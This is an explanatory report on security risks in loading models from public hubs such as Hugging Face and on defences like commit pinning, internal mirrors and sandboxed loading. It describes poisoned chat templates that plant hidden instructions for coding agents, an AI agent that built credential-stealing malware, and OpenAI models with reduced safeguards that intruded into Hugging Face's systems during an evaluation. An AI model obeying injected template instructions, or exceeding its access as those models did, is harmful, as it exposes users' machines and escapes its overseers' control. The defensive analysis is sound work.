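# Internal model mirrors and isolated model loading as defences against untrusted public model hubs

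## What happens when a model from a public hub is loaded?

A model hub is a public website where anyone can publish a machine-learning model and anyone else can download it. The largest, Hugging Face, held more than three million public model repositories in late 2026. Researchers, companies and hobbyists use it to download finished models instead of building their own, much as programmers use public software packages. Downloading a model often takes a single line of Python.

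Loading a model from a public hub may let its publisher run code with all the permissions of the person or server that requested it. Several of the files that come with a model can contain instructions, and the software that opens them runs with those permissions, though people tend to handle a model as data, a very large table of numbers. To judge internal model mirrors or isolated model loading as a defence, one has to know what a repository contains and what software does with each part.

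### What a model repository contains

A model repository is the folder that a hub keeps for one model. Hugging Face builds its repositories on Git, the version-control system that programmers use for source code, so every change becomes a commit with its own hash, a long identifier that Git computes from the content. Hugging Face's *Uploading models* describes a basic repository as two files, the weights (the numbers that training produced) and `config.json` (the settings for building the model). Many repositories hold more. Hugging Face's *custom_generate_example*, a demonstration repository of about two gigabytes, also has a chat template, a list of added tokens, a README and a folder of code.

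| File | What it holds | What software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | The number of layers, their sizes and similar settings; sometimes the names of Python files in the repository | Reads it early, to choose the kind of model to build |
| `model.safetensors` | Weights, as plain numbers with descriptions | Copies the numbers into memory |
| `pytorch_model.bin` | Weights, usually in Python's pickle format | Rebuilds Python objects, which can involve calling functions |
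| `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json`, `added_tokens.json` | Rules for cutting text into tokens, the units a language model reads | Applies them to every input |
| `chat_template.jinja` | A small program that turns a conversation into one run of text | Runs it before each reply |
| Python files | The publisher's own code | Runs them if the user allows it |
| `README.md` | A description for people | Displays it |

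People who run language models on their own computers often use GGUF, a format that stores weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template in a single file. It comes from the developers of llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary hardware. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* reports over 180,000 quantized models (copies with weights rounded to save memory) on Hugging Face in January 2026, about 88 per cent of them in GGUF. According to Düzgün (2026) in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, a GGUF file begins with a header and a table of metadata, followed by a table that gives the position of each tensor (a block of weights), and then the weights. Programs read only the parts of the file listed in the tensor table, and they skip anything added after the last tensor without a warning.

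### One ordinary load

Hugging Face maintains `transformers`, the standard Python library for using language models from the hub. A typical call is `AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("distilbert/distilgpt2")`.

The text in quotation marks gives an account name and a repository name, but no version. The caller can add a revision, which on Hugging Face can be a commit hash, a tag or a branch name. Without one, the library uses the newest commit on the `main` branch. The publisher can add commits to that branch at any time, so the same line of code may deliver different files on different days. If the caller specifies a commit hash, the files are always the same.

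The library then fetches `config.json` and looks up the model's type. If `transformers` already has an implementation of that type, it uses its own Python code for the architecture, as the blogger jifengwu2k explains in *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026). Next it downloads the weights to a local cache folder, normally choosing safetensors over pickle if the repository has both. Finally, it builds a model of the right shape in memory, copies the weights from disk into it and returns an object that can generate text. A similar call, `AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained`, fetches the tokenizer and chat template.

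When loading works as intended, all the code that runs comes from the library, and the publisher supplies only weights and settings. But publishers have several ways to get their own code to run during loading.

### Pickle

Pickle is Python's format for saving objects, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* lists it as the default format for weights in PyTorch, the framework that underlies most of these models. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. The program that reads it follows them in order, adding values such as numbers and text to a stack and bundling the top few items together. Some Python objects need a function call to rebuild them, so the format also has instructions that import a function and call it.

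LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, gives an example of a harmless pickle file. Its `GLOBAL` instruction imports a function that runs system commands. Further instructions put the text `echo hello world` on the stack and package it as the function's argument. `REDUCE` then calls the function with that argument, and `STOP` ends the file. Anyone who opens the file with Python's ordinary pickle reader sees "hello world" on the screen. The reader has done exactly what the format requires, and the file's author could have chosen a different function and text.

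Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has restricted what a pickle may call by default, through a setting named `weights_only`. Older installations and other programs that read pickles have no such limit unless someone adds one, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still describes pickle use as pervasive among the major frameworks.

### Remote code

New model architectures often appear before `transformers` has code for them. The publisher can then put Python files in the repository and add an `auto_map` field to `config.json` that maps the library's general classes to the classes in those files. If a user passes `trust_remote_code=True`, the library downloads the publisher's files and runs them to load the model. By default, the argument is `False` and the library does not run them.

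This feature works as documented, but a user who wants the new model has to agree to run all the code in its files, whether or not that code has to do with the model. The code can run before the library has read any weights, so it works even if the weights are fake.

### Chat templates

A language model reads one continuous text, while a chat is a list of messages from different speakers. The chat template converts the list into text and marks who wrote each message. Publishers write it in Jinja, a template language with conditions and loops, so a template can treat different messages differently. It runs when a conversation starts and before every later reply, so it still runs after a model has loaded cleanly.

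If an application renders a model's chat template with an ordinary Jinja engine, a malicious template can run Python code on the host machine. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-GGUF-101* covers this case. The attack fails in `transformers`, which renders templates in a restricted engine, and in the C++ programs that run GGUF files, whose template engines don't use Python.

Other templates target the model itself, and a restricted template engine doesn't stop them. They add a sentence to the conversation that the user never sees and the model treats as an instruction. Pillar Security reports tests of this attack on 18 models and four inference engines. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that the attacker doesn't need to retrain the model. The damage depends on what the model can do. A chatbot may give a bad answer, while a coding agent with command-line access may carry out the hidden instruction.

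Pillar Security argues that such templates are hard to catch for practical reasons, not technical ones. They are short, readable text, and a person who reads one can see the odd condition in it. Of the roughly 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face, it counted only about 2,600 with distinct templates, few enough for a small team to read. People have mostly not thought of templates as code that needs review.

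One repository from November 2026 combined pickle, remote code and template attacks. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model found on 24 November by researchers at JFrog, which sells tools for storing and checking software packages. The model's configuration pointed to the publisher's Python files, its weight files were pickles containing the same program, and its template tried to break out of Jinja. The program collected keys and passwords. An AI agent had built and tested it, and the first machine it stole from was the agent's own. JFrog knew of no outside victim. Current defaults would have protected a user with PyTorch 2.6 or later who rendered the template through `transformers` and left remote code off. Anyone who had switched remote code on would have lost whatever the program could find.

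### Flaws in the loaders

Even files that contain no code are read by software, and that software has bugs. The best-documented case involves `config.json`, a plain list of names and values. In May 2026, Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* showed that one field in this file could make `transformers` download and run Python code from the hub even when `trust_remote_code` was `False`. The library copied every field in the file onto an internal object without restricting which names were allowed, so a publisher could overwrite internal settings. One of these settings chose the code for attention, the operation by which a language model relates the parts of its input to one another. Since March 2025, the library had been able to fetch such code from the hub as a Python package, which it imported without asking the user.

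Sources disagree about which versions the flaw affects. *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security traced the vulnerable path to a change in version 4.56.0 and found that it also needed an optional package, `kernels`. The narrower range is better supported because it is based on the history of the code. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the 187 days before the fix, but `kernels` had only about 1.7 million downloads over the same period, so perhaps one per cent of the 232 million were exposed. Pluto Security says these were the machines with expensive hardware and cloud credentials, which is plausible, though download statistics can't confirm it. It describes no use of the flaw other than its own demonstration.

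Hugging Face fixed the flaw on 4 March 2026, ten days after it was reported, and mentioned it in one line of the release notes. The public vulnerability record appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, about 23 per cent of weekly installs were still of vulnerable versions.

Similar flaws came to light in the same year. For LightGlue models, `transformers` took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded configuration file, so the publisher could overrule the user, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241*, an entry in an open vulnerability database. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and sound, had three more flaws. According to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026), it downloaded a model in two separate requests and checked for untrusted code only after the first,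 so code that arrived in the second was not checked. In one variant, the publisher could change the repository between the two requests. Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed all three flaws in May 2026. Including the earlier configuration flaw, five flaws found that year let a publisher's code run even when the user left `trust_remote_code` at its default, which forbids it.

In September, CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported a milder problem in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026). Some versions of `transformers` saved a publisher's Python file to the local cache before asking the user for consent. The file did not run, but it stayed on disk even if the user refused. CERT/CC knew of no patch at the time, and warned that a later, trusted load might use the file on systems that reuse the cache.

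In April 2025 researchers disclosed that a crafted file could run code through PyTorch's loading function even with `weights_only` switched on. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records an arithmetic error in the part of llama.cpp that reads GGUF files, which could make the program read and write outside the memory it had set aside. Attackers can sometimes use such errors to take over a program with a file that contains an incorrect number but no code.

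Pluto Security concludes that people should treat every model load as something that may execute code, whatever the flags. A patched installation with default settings does stop the ordinary attacks. Maintainers fixed most of these flaws before the public heard of them, and several needed a special condition, such as an optional package or a custom pipeline. But nobody can tell on a given day which flaws of this kind are still open, and for half a year a `transformers` setting gave careful users less protection than they had every reason to expect.

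### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face developed safetensors as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file begins with the name, shape, number type and position of each tensor, and the rest is numbers. Reading the file cannot import or call anything, as reading a pickle can. Düzgün notes that the loader also rejects a file whose declared tensors do not fill it exactly, so extra data cannot be appended to the end.

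Safetensors makes the weight file safer to load, but it doesn't protect against the other files in the repository. A publisher can still attack through the configuration, the Python files or the chat template, even if the repository contains no weights. Five hours after publishing the fake Llama model, the same account published another with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Safetensors weights can also be harmful. Someone can train a model to misbehave on certain inputs, and researchers showed in 2021 that people can hide malware in the least significant digits of the weights, where it does nothing until another program extracts it.

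GGUF falls between the two. It has no equivalent of pickle's function calls, but the file includes its chat template, and programs that read it accept extra bytes at the end.

### How many malicious models are there?

The best recent count comes from Düzgün, who writes for the security site malspark. On 26 November 2026 he scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the next day. The scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running any of them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, that all five repositories were gone by 29 November, by which time total downloads had reached 2,807.

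Two of the five came from an account named Mir2k, and their effect depended on which revision a user downloaded. On 22 November the account created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty placeholders named after models that people expected soon. The other two offered "uncensored" models that worked normally, but after the last tensor each file also contained a Windows program that gives a stranger control of the computer. The templates were clean until 26 November, when the account replaced them. The models then began each answer with a command that, when copied into a terminal, unpacked and started the program. Loading the files did not run the program, and people who had downloaded them before the change had the program but not the template that triggered it. The other three models, from an account named timdedid, contained no program. When a common phrase appeared, their template inserted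 a fake system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

Five in 3.27 million is about one repository in 650,000, so an organisation that loaded a thousand models at random would have about one chance in 650 of loading a malicious one. But nobody chooses at random. Most repositories get few downloads, and attackers concentrate on names that people search for. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a single impostor of an OpenAI release that reached over 200,000 downloads in May before Hugging Face removed it, more than eighty times the total for all five of the November models. The number of victims was surely much smaller, because download counters measure requests rather than people and the impostor harmed only those who ran its script by hand. Even so, one popular fake can do more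 harm than all the other malicious repositories on the hub. The loss from one bad load also depends on what the loading machine holds, which a count of repositories does not measure.

A scan on one day also misses anything removed before it or added after it. The May impostor was long gone by November, and Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories of the JFrog case two days before Düzgün looked. Three days after he looked, attackers began to put up a wave of fake pages for game cheats. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* gives JFrog's count of at least 201 model repositories and at least 3,501 Spaces, which are small web applications on Hugging Face. A scan of models would not cover the Spaces. If Düzgün had read only templates, and had read them on 25 November, he would have recorded both Mir2k models as clean. One of the timdedid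 templates was also on Ollama, a separate site for sharing models. Whatever its date, a search of templates and file endings would not find a backdoor trained into the weights.

Reported rates also depend on what is counted. Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models and flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). That is a little over one per cent of the models, thousands of times Düzgün's rate, but a suspicious issue is a much weaker finding than a working attack. *Canary*, an undated personal project and a weaker source, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models. These figures therefore do not contradict one another, and none of them gives the probability that a particular company's next download is hostile.

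### What the hub checks

Hugging Face also scans files itself. According to its *Malware Scanning*, a malware scanner checks every file of every repository at each commit, and the site warns visitors if it finds an unsafe file. For pickles, the site also lists the functions that the file imports, so that readers can spot any that do not belong in a set of weights. Outside companies add their own results. Protect AI has done so since October 2024, according to its *4M Models Scanned*, and VirusTotal (2025), which combines the verdicts of many antivirus engines, announced a similar link in October 2025. JFrog also contributes a scanner, which it built to reduce false alarms because code inside model weights is not always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* acknowledges.

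Scanning at each commit is the right design against a publisher who changes a file later, and it requires no effort from the user, but the results are only advisory. Trail of Bits describes a small tag beside the file on a web page, which an engineer doesn't see when loading the model through a script that calls `from_pretrained`. A missing tag may mean that the scan is pending or has failed. Scanners can also miss threats, as when neither the antivirus engines nor the pickle scanners raised an alert on the live Mir2k files. An organisation that wants to enforce rules on which models enter, or limit what a bad model can do once inside, has to add those controls itself.

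An internal model mirror is a copy of hub content that an organisation keeps on its own servers, so that its systems download models from there instead of the hub. Isolated model loading means loading a model in a sandbox, which restricts the files, credentials, network addresses and system functions a program can use. Any code from the publisher that runs during loading then has little to steal and few places to send it.

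## What can go wrong when systems pull models directly from a hub?

Programs that pull a model straight from a hub usually request it by account and model name, as in `distilbert/distilgpt2`, and get whatever files the hub has under that name at the time. This is safe as long as the same people still own the account, the user picked the right account, and nobody has changed the files since someone last checked them. All of these assumptions have failed on Hugging Face, sometimes in researchers' tests and sometimes in real attacks.

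The usual advice is to pin the model by adding a commit hash to the request, so that the hub returns one fixed version. Pinning takes little effort and completely stops some of these attacks, but it does nothing against others.

Many developers don't pin models to a fixed version. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, ran a code-analysis tool over 200 open-source Python projects that use language models, and it flagged unpinned model names in 72 of them, or 36 per cent. The researchers checked 23 of the alarms by hand and found 22 correct, but they did not measure how many cases the tool missed. The count also includes commercial models, where a name such as `gpt-4o` can move to a newer version, so it can't be read as the share of projects that a hostile Hugging Face repository could reach. The tool raised 2,472 of these alarms,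 about 34 for each affected project, because developers who use an unpinned name tend to repeat it throughout their code, so pinning one model may mean editing dozens of lines.

### A name that changes hands

Account names on Hugging Face are unique, but when a user or organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) tested the consequences in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a study for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

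If a company publishes a popular model and later deletes its hub account, programs that request the model get a "not found" error. If someone else then registers the account name and uploads a model under the old model name, the requests succeed again and the programs load the stranger's files. An operator may well assume that a fault on the hub has cleared up.

The takeover is harder to notice if the company moved its model to another account before closing the old one, as it might after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one so that existing code continues to work. If a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and the requests go to the stranger's repository. Users never see an outage, so they have no reason to look at their code. The takeover also removes two warning signs that a careful user could have spotted, the redirect to a different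 author and the missing page for the original one.

The weakness was known before 2025. Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted by the Hugging Face* describes the same takeover under the name AIJacking, and Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* reported the findings in October 2023. Hugging Face publishes no record of past account names, so the researchers collected old ones from the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and looked for those that now redirected elsewhere. They found tens of accounts whose old names were available. They took over one of these names, `sberbank-ai`, which had belonged to `ai-forever`, an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total.

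Hugging Face replied that it had a mechanism, which The Information describes as automatic, to retire old names of its most popular models. The mechanism had missed `sberbank-ai`, so the company added that name to its blocklist by hand. Nearly two years later, Saraf and Balassiano could still register deleted names. This is consistent with the list including only the most popular names, but it could also mean that the list includes renamed accounts and not deleted ones.

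Cloud platforms made the problem larger by copying names from the hub into their own catalogues. Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running machine-learning models, lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few clicks. A green tick shows only that Google has verified that a model can be deployed. Saraf and Balassiano found several listed models whose author accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model of the same name, containing code that connected back to their own servers. When Vertex AI deployed it, they got a command line on the machine that served the model, inside a container with limited access to the rest of Google Cloud.

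The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint that ran the model. They then removed their code from both models. They had reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose author accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. The researchers do not mention a similar change at Microsoft or Hugging Face.

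A customer can be exposed this way without visiting Hugging Face. Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, offers thousands of models that came from the hub, and Saraf and Balassiano found several there whose Hugging Face account names were available to register. They also searched GitHub for open-source projects that fetch models from Hugging Face, extracted the model names and checked whether anyone could register the accounts. Thousands of projects, including some well-known ones, contained at least one such name. Some of the names were in places few people would think to check, such as default settings, documentation and example notebooks.

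The researchers carried out all the takeovers in both studies themselves, and neither study describes a criminal doing the same. The counts, "several" and "thousands", are vague and come from companies that sell protection against this kind of risk. The demonstrations on two of the largest cloud platforms leave little doubt that the method works, but how often anyone has used it is unknown.

Pinning a model to a commit hash works well against this failure. The stranger's repository has different commit hashes, so a request for the original hash finds nothing and the download fails, causing an outage instead of a break-in. Hugging Face also recommended pinning after the 2023 findings. If the stranger uploaded an exact copy of the original history, the hash would match, but the files would be the original ones too.

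The pin has to be a commit hash, because the new owner can create a branch or tag with any name, including the one a program requests. It also has to be set in the system that pulls the model. On Vertex AI and Azure, the platform fetched the model, so a hash in the customer's own code would not have helped.

### A name that imitates another

An attacker who can't take over a trusted name can choose one that looks trustworthy. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, as `openai/privacy-filter`. In May an impostor spread on Hugging Face as `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. Its page copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word and had a working link to OpenAI's own document. The one difference was an instruction to run a setup script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency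 wallets.

HiddenLayer found that the fake had reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names built on one of two patterns, such as a first name and a surname followed by digits. HiddenLayer concludes that the attackers almost certainly inflated both numbers. The account names are strong evidence that the likes were inflated, but the evidence for the downloads is indirect, because the counter doesn't record who made them. Still, an unknown account would hardly have drawn so many people in less than a day.

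Inflated counts matter because many people use them to decide what to trust. A company that let staff use any model with more than 100,000 downloads would have admitted this one. Checking for misspellings would not have caught it either. HiddenLayer calls the case typosquatting, which means registering names that people type by mistake, but `Open-OSS` is an unlikely mistyping of `openai`. The danger is to people who search for "privacy-filter" and choose between two results with the same model name and description. The attackers had probably practised, since HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same script. Another account had uploaded them on 24 April under names that borrowed from popular model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

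A campaign that began in September targeted people who run models on GPU servers with the programs Xinference or GPUStack. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab, that researchers at Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Engineers download tiny models to check that a server works, and few would research the publisher first.

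The attack needed no software flaw and worked on any operator who had switched on `trust_remote_code`. The most popular fake, with 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads, contained no model. It installed a cryptocurrency miner that looked like a Linux system process and restarted itself when someone stopped it. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners did not flag the attack because they look for known malware and dangerous file formats, and this was ordinary Python that did something harmful.

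The campaign continued after Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub where the attacker was also active, took down the accounts that Pluto Security reported. Within days, 19 new repositories appeared, so a list of banned names would soon have been out of date. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular fake, but another account still offered a copy.

The damage researchers could trace was small. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. Nine machines, apparently in one cluster, began mining at the same time and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. But the wallet total does not account for passwords and keys that an intruder could have stolen through remote access. Owners who ran one of these models are advised to replace every credential on the machine, because deleting the miner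 may leave the remote access in place.

Pinning does almost nothing against imitation, because a commit hash can identify a fake as well as a genuine model. Someone who pinned the Qwen2 repository would have received the same miner every time. In the Privacy Filter case, pinning would not even have kept the script's behaviour the same, because it fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, where the attackers could change them at any time without touching the repository. A takedown on the hub also does not remove copies that users have already saved in a local cache or built into a container image.

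A hash helps detect a fake model only if it comes from the real publisher by another route, such as the company's website, because the fake can't match it. Without such a hash, pinning a model is useful only after someone has worked out which account is genuine.

### Files that change under a fixed name

Even if the account is genuine and the user chose it correctly, its owner can still change the files. In one recent case, the Mir2k account replaced its clean chat templates with hostile ones on 26 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that it did this twice in one day, apparently to make the attack work on more computers. A server that pulled the model by name whenever it started would have downloaded the hostile template at its next restart, even though nobody had changed anything on the server.

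A server pinned to the first commit would have kept the clean template and never triggered the hidden program. But this protection depended on the date, since someone who discovered the model on 27 November and pinned it that afternoon, following good practice, would have pinned the hostile version.

Someone who breaks into a hub could change a model without its publisher's involvement. In July 2026 intruders used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's production systems, took cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports more than 17,000 events over one weekend. OpenAI later said that the intruders were its own models, whose safeguards it had deliberately reduced for an evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered any public model. If they had, pinning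 a model to a hash might not have protected users on its own, because the hash in a download request only specifies which version the hub should send. To detect a substitution, the recipient has to recompute the hash or compare the files with digests it recorded earlier.

### Changes during a single load

The files can also change while a program is loading them. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), written for the security company Zafran, describes this flaw and several related ones in diffusers, a library downloaded about seven million times a month.

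Before version 0.38.0, the library checked for untrusted code only during the download, between its two requests, and stopped with an error if the user hadn't allowed the code. It then reread the configuration from the local disk, worked out which Python files the model needed and imported them without checking again, so any imported code that the earlier check had missed would run.

This could happen in several ways:

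| Flaw | Why the check missed the code | Would a pinned commit have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-45804 | The publisher changed the repository between the two requests | Yes, both requests would have returned the same version |
| CVE-2026-44827 | The check and the import stage used different rules to recognise a code file, and one file name fell between them | No, the file is part of the pinned commit |
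| CVE-2026-44513, code from a second repository | The check searched the file list of the first repository | Only if the user had pinned the second repository too |
| CVE-2026-44513, local copy plus code from the hub | The library downloaded no model, so it never reached the check | Not for the model, which was already on disk; the code needed its own pin |
| CVE-2026-44513, local copy with its own code files | The library downloaded nothing, so it never reached the check | No |

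A repository changing between two requests is the most striking of these problems and probably the least dangerous. If the user gives no revision, each request fetches the newest commit at that moment. The gap between requests was about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's local tests, and it exists only on a first download, because a locally cached copy makes the second request unnecessary. An attacker could not target a particular victim this way, but the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly switch a hostile version in and out and catch users whose two requests fell on either side of a switch.

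If a repository had 10,000 first-time loads a day, spread evenly, a load would begin about every nine seconds, and roughly one switch in thirty would catch someone. Anyone whose load began while the hostile version was in place would see the normal refusal message, and someone would eventually report it. An attacker who owned a repository that popular would have easier options. The flaw that depended on a file name needed no timing and worked on everyone who loaded the model, and a pin would not have stopped it.

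Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026, and a GitHub user reported the three variants involving local copies and second repositories. The fix moved the check to the point where the library imports code, so the check now covers every route to that point. Upgrading to 0.38.0 or later protects users from all five flaws, with or without a pin.

Zaban and Shani also found a related problem in `transformers` that affects people who have consented to remote code. Some loading functions record the commit of the configuration file but don't pass it on when they fetch the publisher's Python files. If the publisher has added a commit in the meantime, the library downloads the newer code, prints a warning and runs it, so users may run code that differs from what they read and approved. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw, but Zaban and Shani name no version that fixes it. Pinning a revision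 prevents this. The warning recommends doing so, but it is easy to miss in the output of an automated job.

### What a pinned commit leaves open

Pinning a model to a commit hash fixes only the files in that repository, but models can also depend on other repositories. In `diffusers`, a user can combine weights from one repository with pipeline code from another, and `transformers` has a separate argument, `code_revision`, for the version of the publisher's code. Someone who pins only the weights may still be running the latest version of a stranger's Python code.

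Pluto Security found a configuration flaw in `transformers` that involved a second repository. According to INCIBE, the hostile field in `config.json` named another hub repository, which the attacker controlled, and the code came from there. A reviewer could have read every file at the pinned commit and found no code, only one odd line in `config.json`. The attacker could also have kept the second repository harmless until the review was over. Pinning the main repository to a hash would not have prevented this attack.

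Pinning also doesn't keep a model available. If the owner or Hugging Face deletes the repository, even a request for the right hash fails. Zaban and Shani point out that authors can also remove individual commits from a repository's history, which causes the same failure. Machines with the files in their local cache may carry on for months before a new server or a rebuilt container fails to start. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model and then cloning it to storage that the organisation controls.

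Pinning also blocks corrections. If a publisher repairs a faulty chat template, users of the old commit keep the fault until someone changes the hash. Mahmoudi and colleagues recommend that teams record the exact version with each run and review any update as a change. Pinning therefore becomes a recurring task, and the average affected project has 34 references to maintain.

A local copy solves the availability problem and removes the need to look up a model by its hub name when loading it, but the diffusers flaws show that it doesn't make the files safe. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) describes a load from a local folder with `trust_remote_code` explicitly set to `False`. The folder's index file referred to a Python file for one component of the model, and the library ran it. The only check was in the download function, so loading from disk bypassed it. An organisation that had copied its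 models to internal storage therefore had less protection from this check than one that pulled them from the hub.

The Hacker News (2026) lists manual checks that the maintainers suggested for users who could not upgrade at once. Users should load local folders only from sources they fully trust and have audited, and before loading one they should look for unexpected Python files at the top level and in the component subfolders. If they take pipeline code from a second repository, they should read it first. These checks take a few minutes for one model, but somebody has to repeat them for every model and every new version.

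## How does an internal model mirror work?

Organisations usually create an internal model mirror by adding models to an artifact manager they already run, a server that stores and delivers their software packages. JFrog's Artifactory, a typical example, has offered repositories for Hugging Face models since 2023.

### Why a cache approves nothing

A mirror can be a pull-through cache, which fetches a model from the hub when somebody first requests it and keeps the copy for later requests. It can also be a curated registry, where someone has to approve a model before anyone can download it. The command and the internal address are the same for both, so a developer may not notice the difference until they request a model that nobody in the organisation has used before.

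Suppose an engineer had requested `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, the impostor of May 2026, through a pull-through cache. The cache has no copy, so it fetches the files from Hugging Face and passes them on unchanged. A colleague who asks an hour later gets the same files, only faster. Hugging Face then removes the repository, but this doesn't protect the organisation because the cache still has its copy. Artifactory can delete unused copies, but by default it keeps them indefinitely, according to JFrog's *Remote Repositories*. After a takedown, a plain cache can therefore be worse than direct downloads until someone deletes the copy by hand.

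A curated registry would have returned an error, and the engineer would have had to ask a colleague to inspect the model, though it is unclear how much the inspection would have revealed.

An administrator can narrow a cache in several ways:

- **Name filters.** Artifactory lets administrators list which paths a repository may fetch, and by default it allows all of them. A list of trusted accounts would have stopped the impostor, since `Open-OSS` would not have been on it. But a filter looks only at names, so it does nothing if a trusted account changes its files.
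- **Offline mode.** The cache stops contacting the hub and serves only what it already has. This freezes the collection, including anything bad that someone fetched earlier.
- **A separate approval product.** JFrog sells one named Curation. JFrog's *Set Up Curation Settings for Model Packages* has the administrator switch it on and then enable it for Hugging Face repositories, so a company that has only set up the cache does not have it.

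JFrog also advertises that Artifactory automatically scans incoming models and blocks threats before they enter the network, but this requires connecting the scanner, Xray. Xray indexing is set separately for each remote repository, and a repository with indexing turned off stores and delivers whatever people request.

### One request, step by step

Two environment variables redirect a machine to the mirror, according to JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories*. `HF_ENDPOINT` holds the mirror's address, including the name of the Artifactory repository to use, and `HF_TOKEN` holds an access token that Artifactory issued. The Python library `huggingface_hub`, which `transformers` and `diffusers` use for downloads, reads both variables, so existing code doesn't change.

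When a program then calls `from_pretrained("distilbert/distilgpt2")`, the following happens for each file. The description of the client's behaviour is based on Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, in a version before 1.0.

1. The client looks on its own disk. If the program gave a full commit hash and the file is already there, the client uses it and contacts nobody.
2. Otherwise it sends the mirror a request for a description of the file, without the contents. The path names the account, the model, the revision and the file, as in `distilbert/distilgpt2/resolve/main/config.json`.
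3. The mirror searches its copies for that model and revision. For a commit hash, any copy it has is the right one. For a branch such as `main`, it also has to decide whether its copy is recent enough. Artifactory has a general setting for this, the number of seconds before it checks again for a newer version. At zero it checks every time.
4. If the mirror has no copy, or the copy is too old, it contacts the hub with its own credentials and downloads the file. Artifactory stores it under the model's name, the revision and a timestamp, so older states of `main` remain beside the newest.
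5. The mirror replies with the commit hash, the file's size and its ETag, an identifier for that exact content. The client treats the reply as a failure if any of them is missing, so an ordinary web server with a folder of model files won't work as a mirror for this client.
6. The client downloads the file, compares its size with the one announced and saves it in the local cache.

JFrog tells customers to raise the client's timeouts from ten seconds to a day, because the first person to request a large model may have to wait while the mirror fetches it.

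The freshness setting affects security as well as speed. In the Mir2k case, a cache that checked for updates at every request would have delivered the hostile chat template to the next machine that requested `main`, while a daily check would have delayed it by up to a day. If a machine requests a pinned commit hash instead, the freshness setting doesn't affect which version it receives. Pinning works the same way through a mirror as it does with the hub.

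In step 6 of an ordinary download, the client checks only the file's size. It doesn't recompute the hash, so it relies on the mirror to have sent the right content.

### What any mirror provides

Either kind of mirror can give every machine identical files if the machines request a model by commit hash. If they request it by branch name, the files can change whenever the mirror checks for a newer version, so a server that starts before a check may run different files from one that starts after it.

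Stored models also remain available after they are deleted from the hub. JFrog calls them the organisation's independent copy, unaffected by upstream outages and removals. But a pull-through cache stores only the files that somebody has requested. If every program has loaded the safetensors weights, the cache may have no copy of the GGUF version in the same repository, and nobody may notice until the publisher has deleted it. An organisation that depends on a model can avoid this by downloading the whole repository through the mirror once.

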